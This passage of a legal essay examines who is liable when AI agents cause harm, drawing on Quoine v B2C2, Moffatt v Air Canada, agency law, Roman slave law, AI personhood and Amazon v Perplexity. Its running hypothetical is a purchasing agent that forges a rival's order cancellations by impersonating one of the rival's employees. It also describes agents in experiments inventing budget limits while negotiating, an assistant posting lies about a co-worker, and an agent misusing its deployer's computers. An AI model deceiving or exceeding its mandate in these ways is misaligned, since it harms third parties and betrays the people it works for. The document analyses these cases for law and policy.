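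The best available price was B2C2's. Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of B2C2's software, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for when the exchange had too few offers to calculate a price from. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although under its terms filled orders were irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

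Quoine argued that the two buyers had made a mistake about the price and that B2C2 could not take advantage of it. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knows about the mistake. A court can also set the contract aside if the other party only ought to have known but behaved unconscionably. Nobody at B2C2 was watching the trades, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

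In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal looked to B2C2's programmer, Boonen, to establish what B2C2 knew. Both sides had used deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, so the majority reasoned that the programmer had determined the output. The judges asked whether Boonen had written the software knowing, or having reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would accept the fallback price, and whether he had meant to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything he or B2C2 had learned between the programming and the trades. The trial judge had found that Boonen included the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Quoine therefore lost on the contract claim, by four judges to one. The majority also thought that the buyers had been mistaken about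 how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

Some academics had criticised the trial judge for expecting a programmer to foresee a mistake that had not yet happened. The majority replied that the programmer only needs to have had the type of mistake in mind. This answer works for a fallback price, because someone chose the number and can explain why. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* reproduces the passage in which the trial judge compared the programs to a kitchen blender and wrote that they "have no mind of their own". He expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own.

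No witness could explain the purchasing agent's deception by pointing to a line of code. Everyone at the three firms can truthfully testify that they never considered impersonating a rival's employee. A court that applied the majority's test would then find that nobody knew of the deception, although the messages were plainly deceptive. The test could also reward developers for giving little thought to what their agents might do. The majority limited this danger by counting wilful blindness as actual knowledge, but someone who honestly fails to think about a risk is not wilfully blind to it.

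Contract lawyers face a similar difficulty when an AI agent negotiates terms using its own judgement. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* quotes the scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that an instruction can be too vague to show the intent a contractual promise needs. "Secure scarce stock" might be an example.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would not have examined the programmer's state of mind. He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The answer was easy, because at 6.15 the next morning Boonen had sent Quoine an urgent message about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that traders who use them do not agree to accept the results of an obvious malfunction. His test suits AI agents better, since a judge can apply it when no programmer foresaw the act. Anyone at the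 wholesaler who had read the forged messages would have seen at once that they were lies. But Mance proposed the test for undoing a bargain while the benefit could still be returned and no outsider would suffer. A court would be going much further if it found the wholesaler liable for fraud based on what someone there would have known.

### The airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known case about a company that tried to deny responsibility for its software, could be decided without examining a programmer's state of mind. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page that said the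 airline did not accept claims after travel.

Moffatt bought a one-way ticket from Vancouver to Toronto for $794.98 (in Canadian dollars) and, a few days later, a return ticket for $845.38. An airline employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but still refused to pay. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

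In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether on a fixed page or from the chatbot.

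The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers found that the airline owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

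Lawyers often cite this decision, but it is a small-claims ruling, and the airline sent an employee to argue its case and offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. Rivers inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain it. A better-prepared company might have described its testing and argued that no reasonable precaution would have caught the error. The tribunal would then have had to decide whether the company was responsible for the chatbot's words even if it had not been careless, which Rivers did not need to decide.

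The decision also helps the rival less than it seems to. Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss because Moffatt had relied on the airline's statement. In the rival's case, only its suppliers relied on the forged cancellations.

### Statutes about who answers

California enacted the principle behind *Moffatt* in Civil Code section 1714.46 (Assembly Bill 316), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this section, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm "may not assert" as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

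The statute removes a defense but does not create a new ground for suing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill starts from the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. Defendants may still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. The wholesaler could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did, though not that the agent acted by itself. Both arguments would rest on largely the same evidence, so a good lawyer would argue that the agent's action was unforeseeable.

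*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) answers the foreseeability argument by noting that courts in several countries require a defendant to foresee only the kind of harm, not the precise way it happens. On this view, deployers should plan for an agent's unpredictability, because AI agents have already exceeded their instructions in reported incidents. This would close much of the gap that the California statute leaves, though a judge would still have to decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm.

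The European Union puts more of the burden on makers. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Victims must prove that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is too complex for a victim to prove these things without excessive difficulty, a court may presume them. Blycha and colleagues note that judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold.

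The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it could help a consumer whose AI agent deletes years of family photographs. It would not help the rival, because it leaves businesses' financial losses to other law. The Commission withdrew a separate European proposal on fault-based claims that might have helped with those losses.

In the United States, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would also classify AI systems as products. According to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), which opposes the bill, it would make developers liable for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. So classifying software as a product does not by itself spare a victim from proving fault. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion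 draft with one Republican backer, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule fits the rival's case better than the others do, because the rival is a third party and nobody intended the forgery. But the rival could collect only if the final wording covered purely financial losses.

### What the word "tool" leaves out

Unlike a hammer, an AI agent can choose how to pursue the goal it is given, as the wholesaler's agent did when it chose impersonation. Gervais and Nay report experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing their objectives after repeated failures and developed negotiating strategies that nobody had programmed. They argue that treating such conduct as mere mechanical output strains both common sense and legal doctrine. They still want humans and companies to answer for it, partly through the rules that make employers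 liable for what their employees do.

"The AI agent is a tool" is therefore also a legal fiction, at least when the agent decides how to reach a goal. Kelsen would say that the rule does not need it, and article 7 of the model law would work equally well if UNCITRAL deleted the word "tools" from its guide. The fiction does no harm for contracts, but it can where liability depends on a state of mind. A judge who believes that the agent is only a tool will look for the person who used it to deceive, find nobody, and may conclude that there was no deception, in which case a fiction meant to keep people answerable would release them from liability.

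Even if a judge attributes the act to the user, the user may not be liable for it. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning has hit the car in front, but has not been negligent. If the wholesaler tested its agent, kept its instructions lawful and followed industry practice, a court could hold that the wholesaler sent the forged messages but took reasonable care. The software firm and the laboratory could make similar arguments. If those succeeded too, no one would be liable to the rival, and the responsibility gap would remain.

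A legislature could close this gap by making users pay regardless of fault, but some users have no real control over the software. Under such a rule, if a florist subscribed to the same purchasing agent, left every setting as it was and asked for roses before Valentine's Day, the florist would have to pay if the agent cancelled a competitor's orders, despite having taken reasonable care. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that parties often use systems that others design and operate, over which they have limited control. The model law preserves any claim the florist has against the provider but does not create one, and providers can limit their liability in their contracts. Quoine's terms, for example, disclaimed responsibility for any loss customers suffered by using its exchange.

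Blycha and colleagues describe strict liability for deployers as an open question. They warn that it could discourage people from using AI agents at all if there is no practical way to manage and insure the risk. That would be a serious problem for the florist, but the wholesaler, with its $30 million, can more easily buy insurance or bear the loss.

### Allen and Gamper's middle course

Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject Midgley's choice between tool and colleague. Their paper *Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency*, 2026) opposes both legal personality for AI systems and the "simplistic" view that they are mere tools. They analyse machine behaviour under four headings: artifactuality (the system's nature as a made thing), affordance (what it enables people to do), agentivity (how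 far it behaves like an agent) and attribution (to whom its acts belong). They argue that liability must in the end attach to a human being or an existing legal person, such as a company, however much like an agent the system behaves.

Allen and Gamper vary the kind of liability according to how transparent, supervised and predictable the system is. At one end of their range, a victim has to prove fault in the usual way. Further along, the responsible person is strictly liable, and some uses should be prohibited.

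Liability could depend on how closely a business supervises its agent. If a wholesaler has an employee approve each message its agent drafts, and the employee carelessly lets a forged cancellation through, ordinary negligence law can deal with the mistake because there is a human decision to examine. Another wholesaler might let its agent write to suppliers unsupervised, using a model whose reasoning nobody can reliably follow. No person decides whether to send those messages, so requiring proof of fault would reward the wholesaler for removing human review. Strict liability makes more sense in that case, and it also gives the wholesaler a reason to restore that review. This approach would make liability less predictable, however. Businesses would need to know in advance how much supervision was enough to keep them under the fault rule, and a legislature would still have to choose which of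 the firms behind an agent should pay.

### Whether the rival gets paid

The instrument view gives the clearest results for the suppliers. Any purchase the agent made in the wholesaler's name binds the wholesaler. The forged cancellations were the wholesaler's acts, not the rival's, so the rival can argue that its orders still stand. A supplier that has to compensate the rival could then try to recover from the wholesaler on the ground that the supplier, like Moffatt, relied on a false statement. The supplier would have to show that the wholesaler owed it a duty of care, which is more likely if the two already did business together. After at least two lawsuits, some of the $6 million might come out of the wholesaler's $30 million.

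A direct claim is harder for the rival to win. In California, and probably elsewhere, the wholesaler cannot defend itself by blaming the software. But the rival still has to prove either fraud, when no person intended to deceive anyone, or negligence, which raises difficulties about financial loss and foreseeability.

Strict liability for the wholesaler would remove most of these difficulties, and it need not make the wholesaler more cautious than negligence law does. Under either rule, a sensible wholesaler pays an employee to approve the agent's messages only if that costs less than the expected loss. If it reasonably skips the approvals and the unlikely deception happens, the wholesaler compensates the rival under strict liability, whereas the rival bears the loss under negligence law. Strict liability also makes the wholesaler estimate the odds of deception with its own money at stake,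 instead of arguing about them in court afterwards.

If the florist's agent had sent the forgeries, the rival would collect the florist's $40,000 under the same rule and still be $5.96 million short. The rival could recover the rest only under a rule that also made the software firm or the laboratory liable.

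## The view that an AI agent should be treated like an employee or legal agent

Businesses already bear liability for their staff regardless of their own fault, so making the wholesaler pay on the same basis would be a less drastic reform than it may sound. If one of the wholesaler's human buyers had forged the cancellations, the rival could probably have collected the whole $6 million from the wholesaler without proving that any manager was careless. Supporters of the employee view want the same result when an AI agent does the buyer's job.

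### How principals and employers become liable

A legal agent's contract binds the principal if the agent had authority to make it. An agent has actual authority to do whatever the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. A human buyer whose manager says "secure scarce stock" can order parts, and perhaps pay a little over the usual price, but cannot sell the warehouse to raise the money.

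Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal did. Suppose the wholesaler makes someone head of purchasing but privately forbids her to place orders above $50,000. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can enforce a $90,000 order. Apparent authority can also make a principal liable for an agent's lies. In the English case *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a law firm's clerk tricked a client into signing her cottages over to him. The House of Lords held the firm liable because it had put the clerk in charge of that kind of business, even though he had acted for his own benefit.

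An employer is also liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer hired and supervised them carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability or *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), which Gervais and Nay cite, employees act within that scope when they do assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control.

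An employer can be liable even for an act it had forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled his horse-drawn bus in front of a competitor's bus, which overturned. The company had given its drivers written instructions not to obstruct other buses. The court held that the company was still liable if the driver had been doing his job, however badly, and trying to serve the company's interests.

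The usual justification for holding employers liable is that they profit from the work, decide how their staff do it and can spread the cost of mishaps through prices or insurance. The same is true of a wholesaler that uses an AI agent. Gervais and Nay add that businesses usually understand the systems they deploy better than outsiders do. But human employees who commit fraud also risk lawsuits, dismissal and prison, whereas with an AI agent, the employer's liability would be the only deterrent.

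### Why a computer program cannot be a legal agent

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement's definition of agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning one that requires loyalty, between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. A program is not a person in law, so it cannot give legal consent or owe anyone loyalty. Under the Restatement's official comments, a computer program therefore can be neither a principal nor a legal agent. The comments describe programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way that nobody expected.

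In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White proposed a way around this. Courts would treat some programs as "constructive agents", applying the rules on authority without requiring the program to be a person or to consent. They could then separate what a deployer authorised from what it did not. If the purchasing agent used its account to buy a racehorse, a judge could ask whether the seller had any reason to think the wholesaler's software was authorised to buy horses, and release the wholesaler from the contract if not.

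Other scholars have focused on torts. Anat Lior compared AI systems to employees in 2020, and the law professor Mihailis Diamantis has proposed treating an algorithm as a company's employee if the company controls and benefits from it. Stanford researchers also suggested vicarious liability, along with compulsory insurance, in *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (Stanford HAI, 2021).

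Kolt is more cautious. He notes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be legal agents at common law, and uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong when people delegate. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods the agent may use, when it must report back and whether it may pass work on to other agents. Principals normally deal with such gaps by rewarding, monitoring and punishing their agents. Kolt doubts that these methods will work well on software that acts too fast for people to follow and makes decisions they cannot interpret.

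### The Roman slave and his fund

Roman lawyers had to deal with intelligent agents who were not legal persons, namely enslaved people. A slave could not own property, and a creditor could not sue him. Yet slaves ran shops, commanded ships and lent money. Many managed a *peculium*, a fund of money and goods that the master set aside for them but still legally owned.

The praetor, the magistrate who let foreigners sue as if they were citizens, gave the slave's creditors several ways to sue the master, which Gaius describes in his *Institutes*. The master owed the whole debt if he had ordered the transaction, or if he had put the slave in charge of a shop or a ship and the transaction was part of that business. Otherwise he owed only as much as the fund was worth, plus anything he had gained from the deal himself.

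Suppose a slave bought wine on credit for 10,000 sesterces without his master's orders. His fund was worth 6,000, but he owed his master 2,000, which the master could deduct first, leaving 4,000 for the seller. If the master's household had drunk 3,000 sesterces' worth of the wine, the seller could claim that as well, for a total of 7,000. A master who knew that the slave was trading with the fund lost his right to deduct first and had to share the trading stock with the other creditors in proportion to their claims.

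Different rules applied if a slave stole or damaged something. The victim sued the master, who could either pay the damages or hand over the slave (noxal surrender). Gaius explains that it would be unjust for a slave's wrongdoing to cost the master more than the slave was worth. If the master sold the slave before the lawsuit, the victim had to sue the buyer. Roman jurists did not allow surrender if the master had known about the wrong and could have prevented it. He then had to pay in full.

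### What a digital peculium would copy

Ugo Pagallo, an Italian legal philosopher, and other writers have suggested giving AI agents a "digital peculium", a fund that would pay their obligations and cap what their owners could lose. People dealing with an agent could check the size of its fund beforehand.

The wholesaler's $200,000 operating account looks like such a fund. Suppose the purchasing agent orders $500,000 of parts on credit. If the law copied only the peculium, the supplier could collect at most $200,000. But the wholesaler put the agent in charge of purchasing, much as a Roman master put a slave in charge of a shop, and a Roman court would have made the master pay the full price. Even without that appointment, the wholesaler would owe the supplier whatever it gained from the parts. A legislature that copied the cap without these exceptions would give owners more protection than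 Roman masters had.

Noxal surrender would work even worse. A skilled slave was expensive, so a master who handed one over to the victim lost something valuable, and the victim gained it. If the wholesaler handed over its purchasing agent, the rival would receive a copy of a program that the wholesaler could replace the same day.

The model also faces a moral objection, because the Roman rules let masters profit from the intelligence of people they owned and then hand those people over to settle claims for damages. A writer who presents this as clever commercial law adopts the master's point of view. Defenders can answer that they are borrowing an accounting method without approving of slavery, and that software is not a person being wronged. This answer is good enough for today's purchasing software, but it would fail if some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own.

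The defenders also gain little from the comparison. Lawyers can design a capped fund without mentioning slaves, and the Roman fund worked partly because slaves were human. A slave could hope to buy his freedom with what he saved, so he had a reason to manage the fund carefully. An AI agent has no such reason unless somebody builds one in.

### Vicarious liability without a wrongdoer

An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee commits a tort, and only someone with a legal duty can commit one. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that AI agents currently have no legal duties, so saying that they should obey the law is a bit like saying that cows should. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who replaces a start-up's whole team with AI agents and no longer supervises them. If the agents infringe a patent, a court may struggle to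 hold the founder vicariously liable, because no employee has broken the law.

O'Keefe compares two solutions. Under the "fictive approach", an AI agent has broken the law if a human would have broken it by doing the same thing. Under the "actual approach", legislators or courts would make AI agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have any rights. O'Keefe prefers the actual approach, which comes from "Law-Following AI", an article he wrote with colleagues. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break the law for their principals. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical commentary, explains that they worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would follow their principals' orders, legal or not.

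| | Fictive approach | Actual approach |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "the AI agent broke the law" | A human who did this would have broken it | The AI agent had a legal duty and breached it |
| Legal status of the AI agent | None | Legal actor, with duties but not necessarily rights |
| Laws written only for AI agents | Need a separate rule | Can apply directly |
| What vicarious liability needs | A rule treating the imagined human's tort as enough | A tort by the AI agent itself |

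O'Keefe's main objection to the fictive approach is that AI agents may soon do things no human could do, such as copying themselves, dealing with hundreds of people at once or erasing their own memories. Jurors would then have to imagine a human doing the same. The purchasing case avoids this problem because anyone can imagine a buyer sending a forged email. It would be harder to judge if one copy of the agent looked up the name of the rival's employee, another wrote the cancellations from a template, and a third sent them without any record of who was really writing. Jurors would have to decide whether to imagine three humans, who might each be innocent, or one human who did all of it and would not be.

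A court could decide to treat the copies as one human. Courts have made similar decisions about companies. Gervais and Nay note that judges sometimes combine what several employees knew in order to convict a company of a crime. The actual approach also requires this decision, and O'Keefe himself lists the treatment of multiple copies among the rules lawmakers may still have to develop.

Comparing an AI agent with a human can also give a clear but wrong answer. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when humans do them but harmful when AI systems do them faster or on a larger scale. If one buyer may lawfully ask a supplier about its stock, the fictive approach gives no obvious reason to condemn an agent that asks a million times an hour. A duty for AI agents would help only if it were written to cover such conduct.

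O'Keefe also argues that the fictive approach cannot apply laws that only an AI agent could break. If a statute required AI agents to identify themselves as software, no human could violate it, so there would be no human violation to compare the agent's conduct with. This is correct, but the legislature could order deployers not to use agents that hide that they are software, which would place the duty on someone with money to lose.

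His last objection is that vicarious liability requires a tort and the fictive approach does not supply one, so lawmakers would have to change that rule too. A legislature could do this with one sentence making deployers liable for anything their AI agents do that would be a tort if an employee had done it. O'Keefe acknowledges this option but considers the actual approach simpler. But a judge without such a statute would have to take a new step under either approach, and inventing a class of legal actors is a larger step than the fictive approach requires.

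The actual approach has a risk of its own. A finding that the purchasing agent broke its legal duty would be literally true, and a wholesaler's lawyer could use it to suggest that the real culprit had been found. Bentham's method of rewriting such sentences shows that nobody has to pay for the breach until another rule makes the wholesaler pay. O'Keefe and his colleagues rely mainly on the agent's design to make the duty effective. The critical commentary replies that developers train modern AI systems instead of writing their behaviour as code, so they cannot simply program the systems to obey.

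Duties without rights also have an ugly precedent in American slave law. O'Keefe does not rule out rights for AI agents, and argues that legal-actor status would make them easier to grant later.

### Attributing a state of mind to software

A court that compares the agent with a human still has to decide what that imagined human knew and wanted. For example, a buyer who passes on a false cancellation by email commits fraud if they know it is false, but not if they do so by mistake.

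Gervais and Nay propose five factors that courts could use to attribute a state of mind to software, much as they already do to companies. A court would consider how independently the system chose its methods, whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles, and whether its makers designed it to win people's trust. It would also consider how hard the system's behaviour is to explain, and whether the deployer used it in a sensitive field such as finance or health care. An AI agent might meet the standard for a tort but not the one for a crime.

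Their experiments on persistence and negotiation are relevant to some of these factors. In fifty trials, an AI agent had to build server software while the researchers broke its tools and files. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, AI agents invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions, although nobody had told them to mislead each other.

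Inventing a budget limit is closer to ordinary haggling than to impersonating a competitor's employee, and simulated negotiations cannot show how often agents deceive people in real businesses. But the experiments make it harder for a deployer to call deception a freak accident. They also suggest that a court in the purchasing case could look at the agent's records. If these show that the agent searched for the name of an employee at the rival, copied that person's signature and tried a second supplier after the first asked questions, a judge could reasonably treat the deception as deliberate.

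Two of the five factors, how hard the agent's behaviour is to explain and whether it works in a setting such as a hospital, are not evidence of intention. They are reasons for holding someone liable when intention is hard to prove, and a court that used them would be clearer if it said so.

Gervais and Nay also cite an alternative from the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. A court can judge the conduct by an objective standard, usually what a reasonable person would have done, instead of attributing an intention. This avoids the puzzle about software minds, but the rival would again have to sue in negligence, which restricts claims for purely financial losses.

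Some critics think that attributing intentions to software amounts to granting it personhood. Gervais and Nay answer that the attribution applies to one legal question at a time, gives the software no rights and leaves the principal responsible. On their account, a court would use the agent's intention to help establish that the wholesaler must pay, and would never order the agent to pay.

### The software vendor as the employers' legal agent

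In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in San Francisco applied agency law to AI without treating any software as a legal agent. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used it and was rejected every time. He and three other named applicants claim that Workday's AI discriminates by age, race, sex or disability.

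American discrimination statutes cover employers and their agents, so Mobley argued that Workday was the employers' legal agent. The court allowed this claim to proceed in July 2024. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, describes how the judge contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. An employer might use a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40 from a list of applicants, but the program's maker takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by rejecting some applicants and recommending others.

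In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join if their applications went through Workday's AI features. If an employer chose the screening criteria itself, the court treats Workday like a spreadsheet maker. Liability may therefore depend on whether the vendor's AI or the employer's settings led to a rejection. The applicants will find it harder to prove which one did because the court has refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data and has let it keep its bias tests of one tool confidential.

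Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday in June 2026. In November, Workday asked the court to break up the collective, which Mills (2026) puts at about 15,000 people in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The next major hearing is on 9 March 2027.

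Treating Workday as an agent adds a defendant with assets, and using its software does not shield the employers from liability. By the same reasoning, the rival could argue that the software firm took over the wholesaler's purchasing and is responsible for how its product did the job. The analogy is limited, however, because some discrimination claims succeed on proof that a practice harmed a protected group, regardless of intent. In those cases, the court may never have to decide what knowledge to attribute to the software.

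### Whose authority a shopping agent carries

A shopper can authorize a friend to spend her money, but not to enter a shop that has banned him. *Amazon v. Perplexity* raises this problem for AI agents. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon using a customer's account. Amazon sued Perplexity over this in November 2025.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and the judge did not think a customer's consent was enough.

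The appeal depended on who had gained access to Amazon's computers. Stockopedia reported that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be handing Perplexity the key and Perplexity might then be entering the computers. That would have made Perplexity something like the customer's legal agent. Another judge, John Hinderaker, asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled the order. It held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" and that it is the customer who accesses Amazon. Rijo (2026) explains the technical basis for the ruling in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the customer's computer, and the assistant sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The court held that receiving pictures and sending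 instructions did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers.

The judges adopted the instrument view, but only for one word in two computer-crime statutes, one federal and one Californian. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as saying they were not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. Amazon's lawyers could therefore still argue that a software firm is liable for what its agent does.

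The ruling helps Perplexity but may expose its customers. If the customer is the one gaining access, Amazon can claim that the customer broke its website's terms, which the court noted Amazon remains free to set. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary users criminals. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, adds that a software provider might become the responsible party if it did more to help its users, but that nobody yet knows how much more. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects developers to respond by running agents through their users' own browsers and devices. A company could then reduce its liability by running the same software on its customers' computers instead of its own.

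Amazon asked for a rehearing, but on 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has returned to the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed a new complaint there on 21 September, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of having misled the appeal judges. Around the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, stating in a notice that unauthorised AI agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

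### Was the deception part of the agent's job?

The rules on authority strengthen the rival's argument that its orders still stand, because the rival had never authorised the purchasing agent to act for it and had done nothing to make the suppliers think otherwise.

The rival would rely on vicarious liability against the wholesaler. Under the fictive approach, a court would imagine a human buyer who impersonated one of the rival's employees to cancel the rival's orders. That buyer would have committed a tort by deliberately interfering with the rival's contracts. Because the tort is intentional, the usual limits on recovering financial loss in negligence would not apply.

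The remaining question is whether the deception fell within the agent's task. The wholesaler will say that it wanted stock and never authorised lies. The bus company made much the same argument in 1862 and lost. The wholesaler's agent was doing its assigned work, and the forgeries served the wholesaler's goal of getting scarce goods before its competitors. Gervais and Nay would define the task as broadly as the instructions, so "secure scarce stock" would cover a great deal. On these facts the wholesaler would probably owe the full $6 million, and could pay it.

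Other cases would be harder. Under the Restatement, an employer is not liable for an employee's independent course of conduct if the employee does not intend it to serve any purpose of the employer. If the purchasing agent used the wholesaler's computers to mine cryptocurrency and crashed a neighbouring firm's network, the wholesaler could argue that this had nothing to do with purchasing. If that argument succeeded, the neighbouring firm would have nobody to sue under this view, whereas the victim of a human employee could still sue the employee. The exception is therefore more dangerous when applied to software than to people.

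The Stanford researchers describe an assistant that hears its owner complain about a co-worker and posts vicious lies about that person online. The assistant was trying to help its owner, but nobody had asked it to act against the co-worker. A court that considered only the assigned work would not hold the owner liable, but a court that considered whom the assistant was trying to serve might. A legislature could avoid the dispute by making deployers liable for everything their agents do with the access they are given.

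Courts would also have to decide who the employer is. The florist who rents the same purchasing agent and changes none of its settings is in a different position from the wholesaler. English courts faced a similar problem in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), in which a harbour board had hired out a crane with its driver, who injured someone while working for the hirers. Although the contract called him the hirers' employee, the House of Lords held the board liable because the hirers could tell him what to lift but not how to work the crane.

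The florist can likewise tell the agent to find roses but has little say in how it does so. If a court treated the software firm as the employer, the rival could claim against the firm's $5 million instead of the florist's $40,000. The firm could not avoid liability by writing into its contract that the agent works for the florist.

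## The view that an AI agent should be a legal person in its own right

The rival would not need to work out who employs the purchasing agent if it could sue the agent itself. But the agent would first have to be a legal person that can own and owe money. Lawyers were considering this possibility by 1992, long before anyone could build such an agent.

The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* distinguishes two grounds for AI personhood. One is preventing suffering, if AI systems turn out to be capable of it. The other is expediency, which is why societies made companies persons. Only expediency bears on who pays the $6 million, because a law against mistreating AI agents would protect the purchasing agent without making it owe anyone anything. The rival view therefore requires the duties that come with legal personhood, which Kurki calls "onerous" legal personhood in *The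 Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*.

### Solum's artificial trustee

The American law professor Lawrence Solum asked in a 1992 article whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. He imagined the change happening in stages. At first, a program advises a human trustee on investments. Later, the trustee routinely follows the program's advice and does little except sign documents. Finally, someone setting up a new trust leaves out the human trustee, because a human would charge fees and might steal the money.

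One objection is that a trustee who mismanages the fund must repay it, and a program has nothing to repay it with. Solum answered that an AI trustee could carry insurance. Punishment is harder to replace, although a program with no use for money would have less reason to steal it. Another objection is that trustees sometimes have to make decisions that nobody foresaw when the trust began. Solum thought this objection depended mainly on what the program could do, which would become clear with experience.

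The trustee is a favorable example for personhood because a trust already has its own fund, and whoever creates it can choose the trustee and insist on insurance. The rival, by contrast, never chose to deal with the purchasing agent and had no chance to ask about its insurance.

### Europe's "electronic persons"

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a public register. The most controversial was a "specific legal status for robots", under which the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Another option would have limited the liability of manufacturers, owners and users who paid into the compensation fund, from which victims could have claimed.

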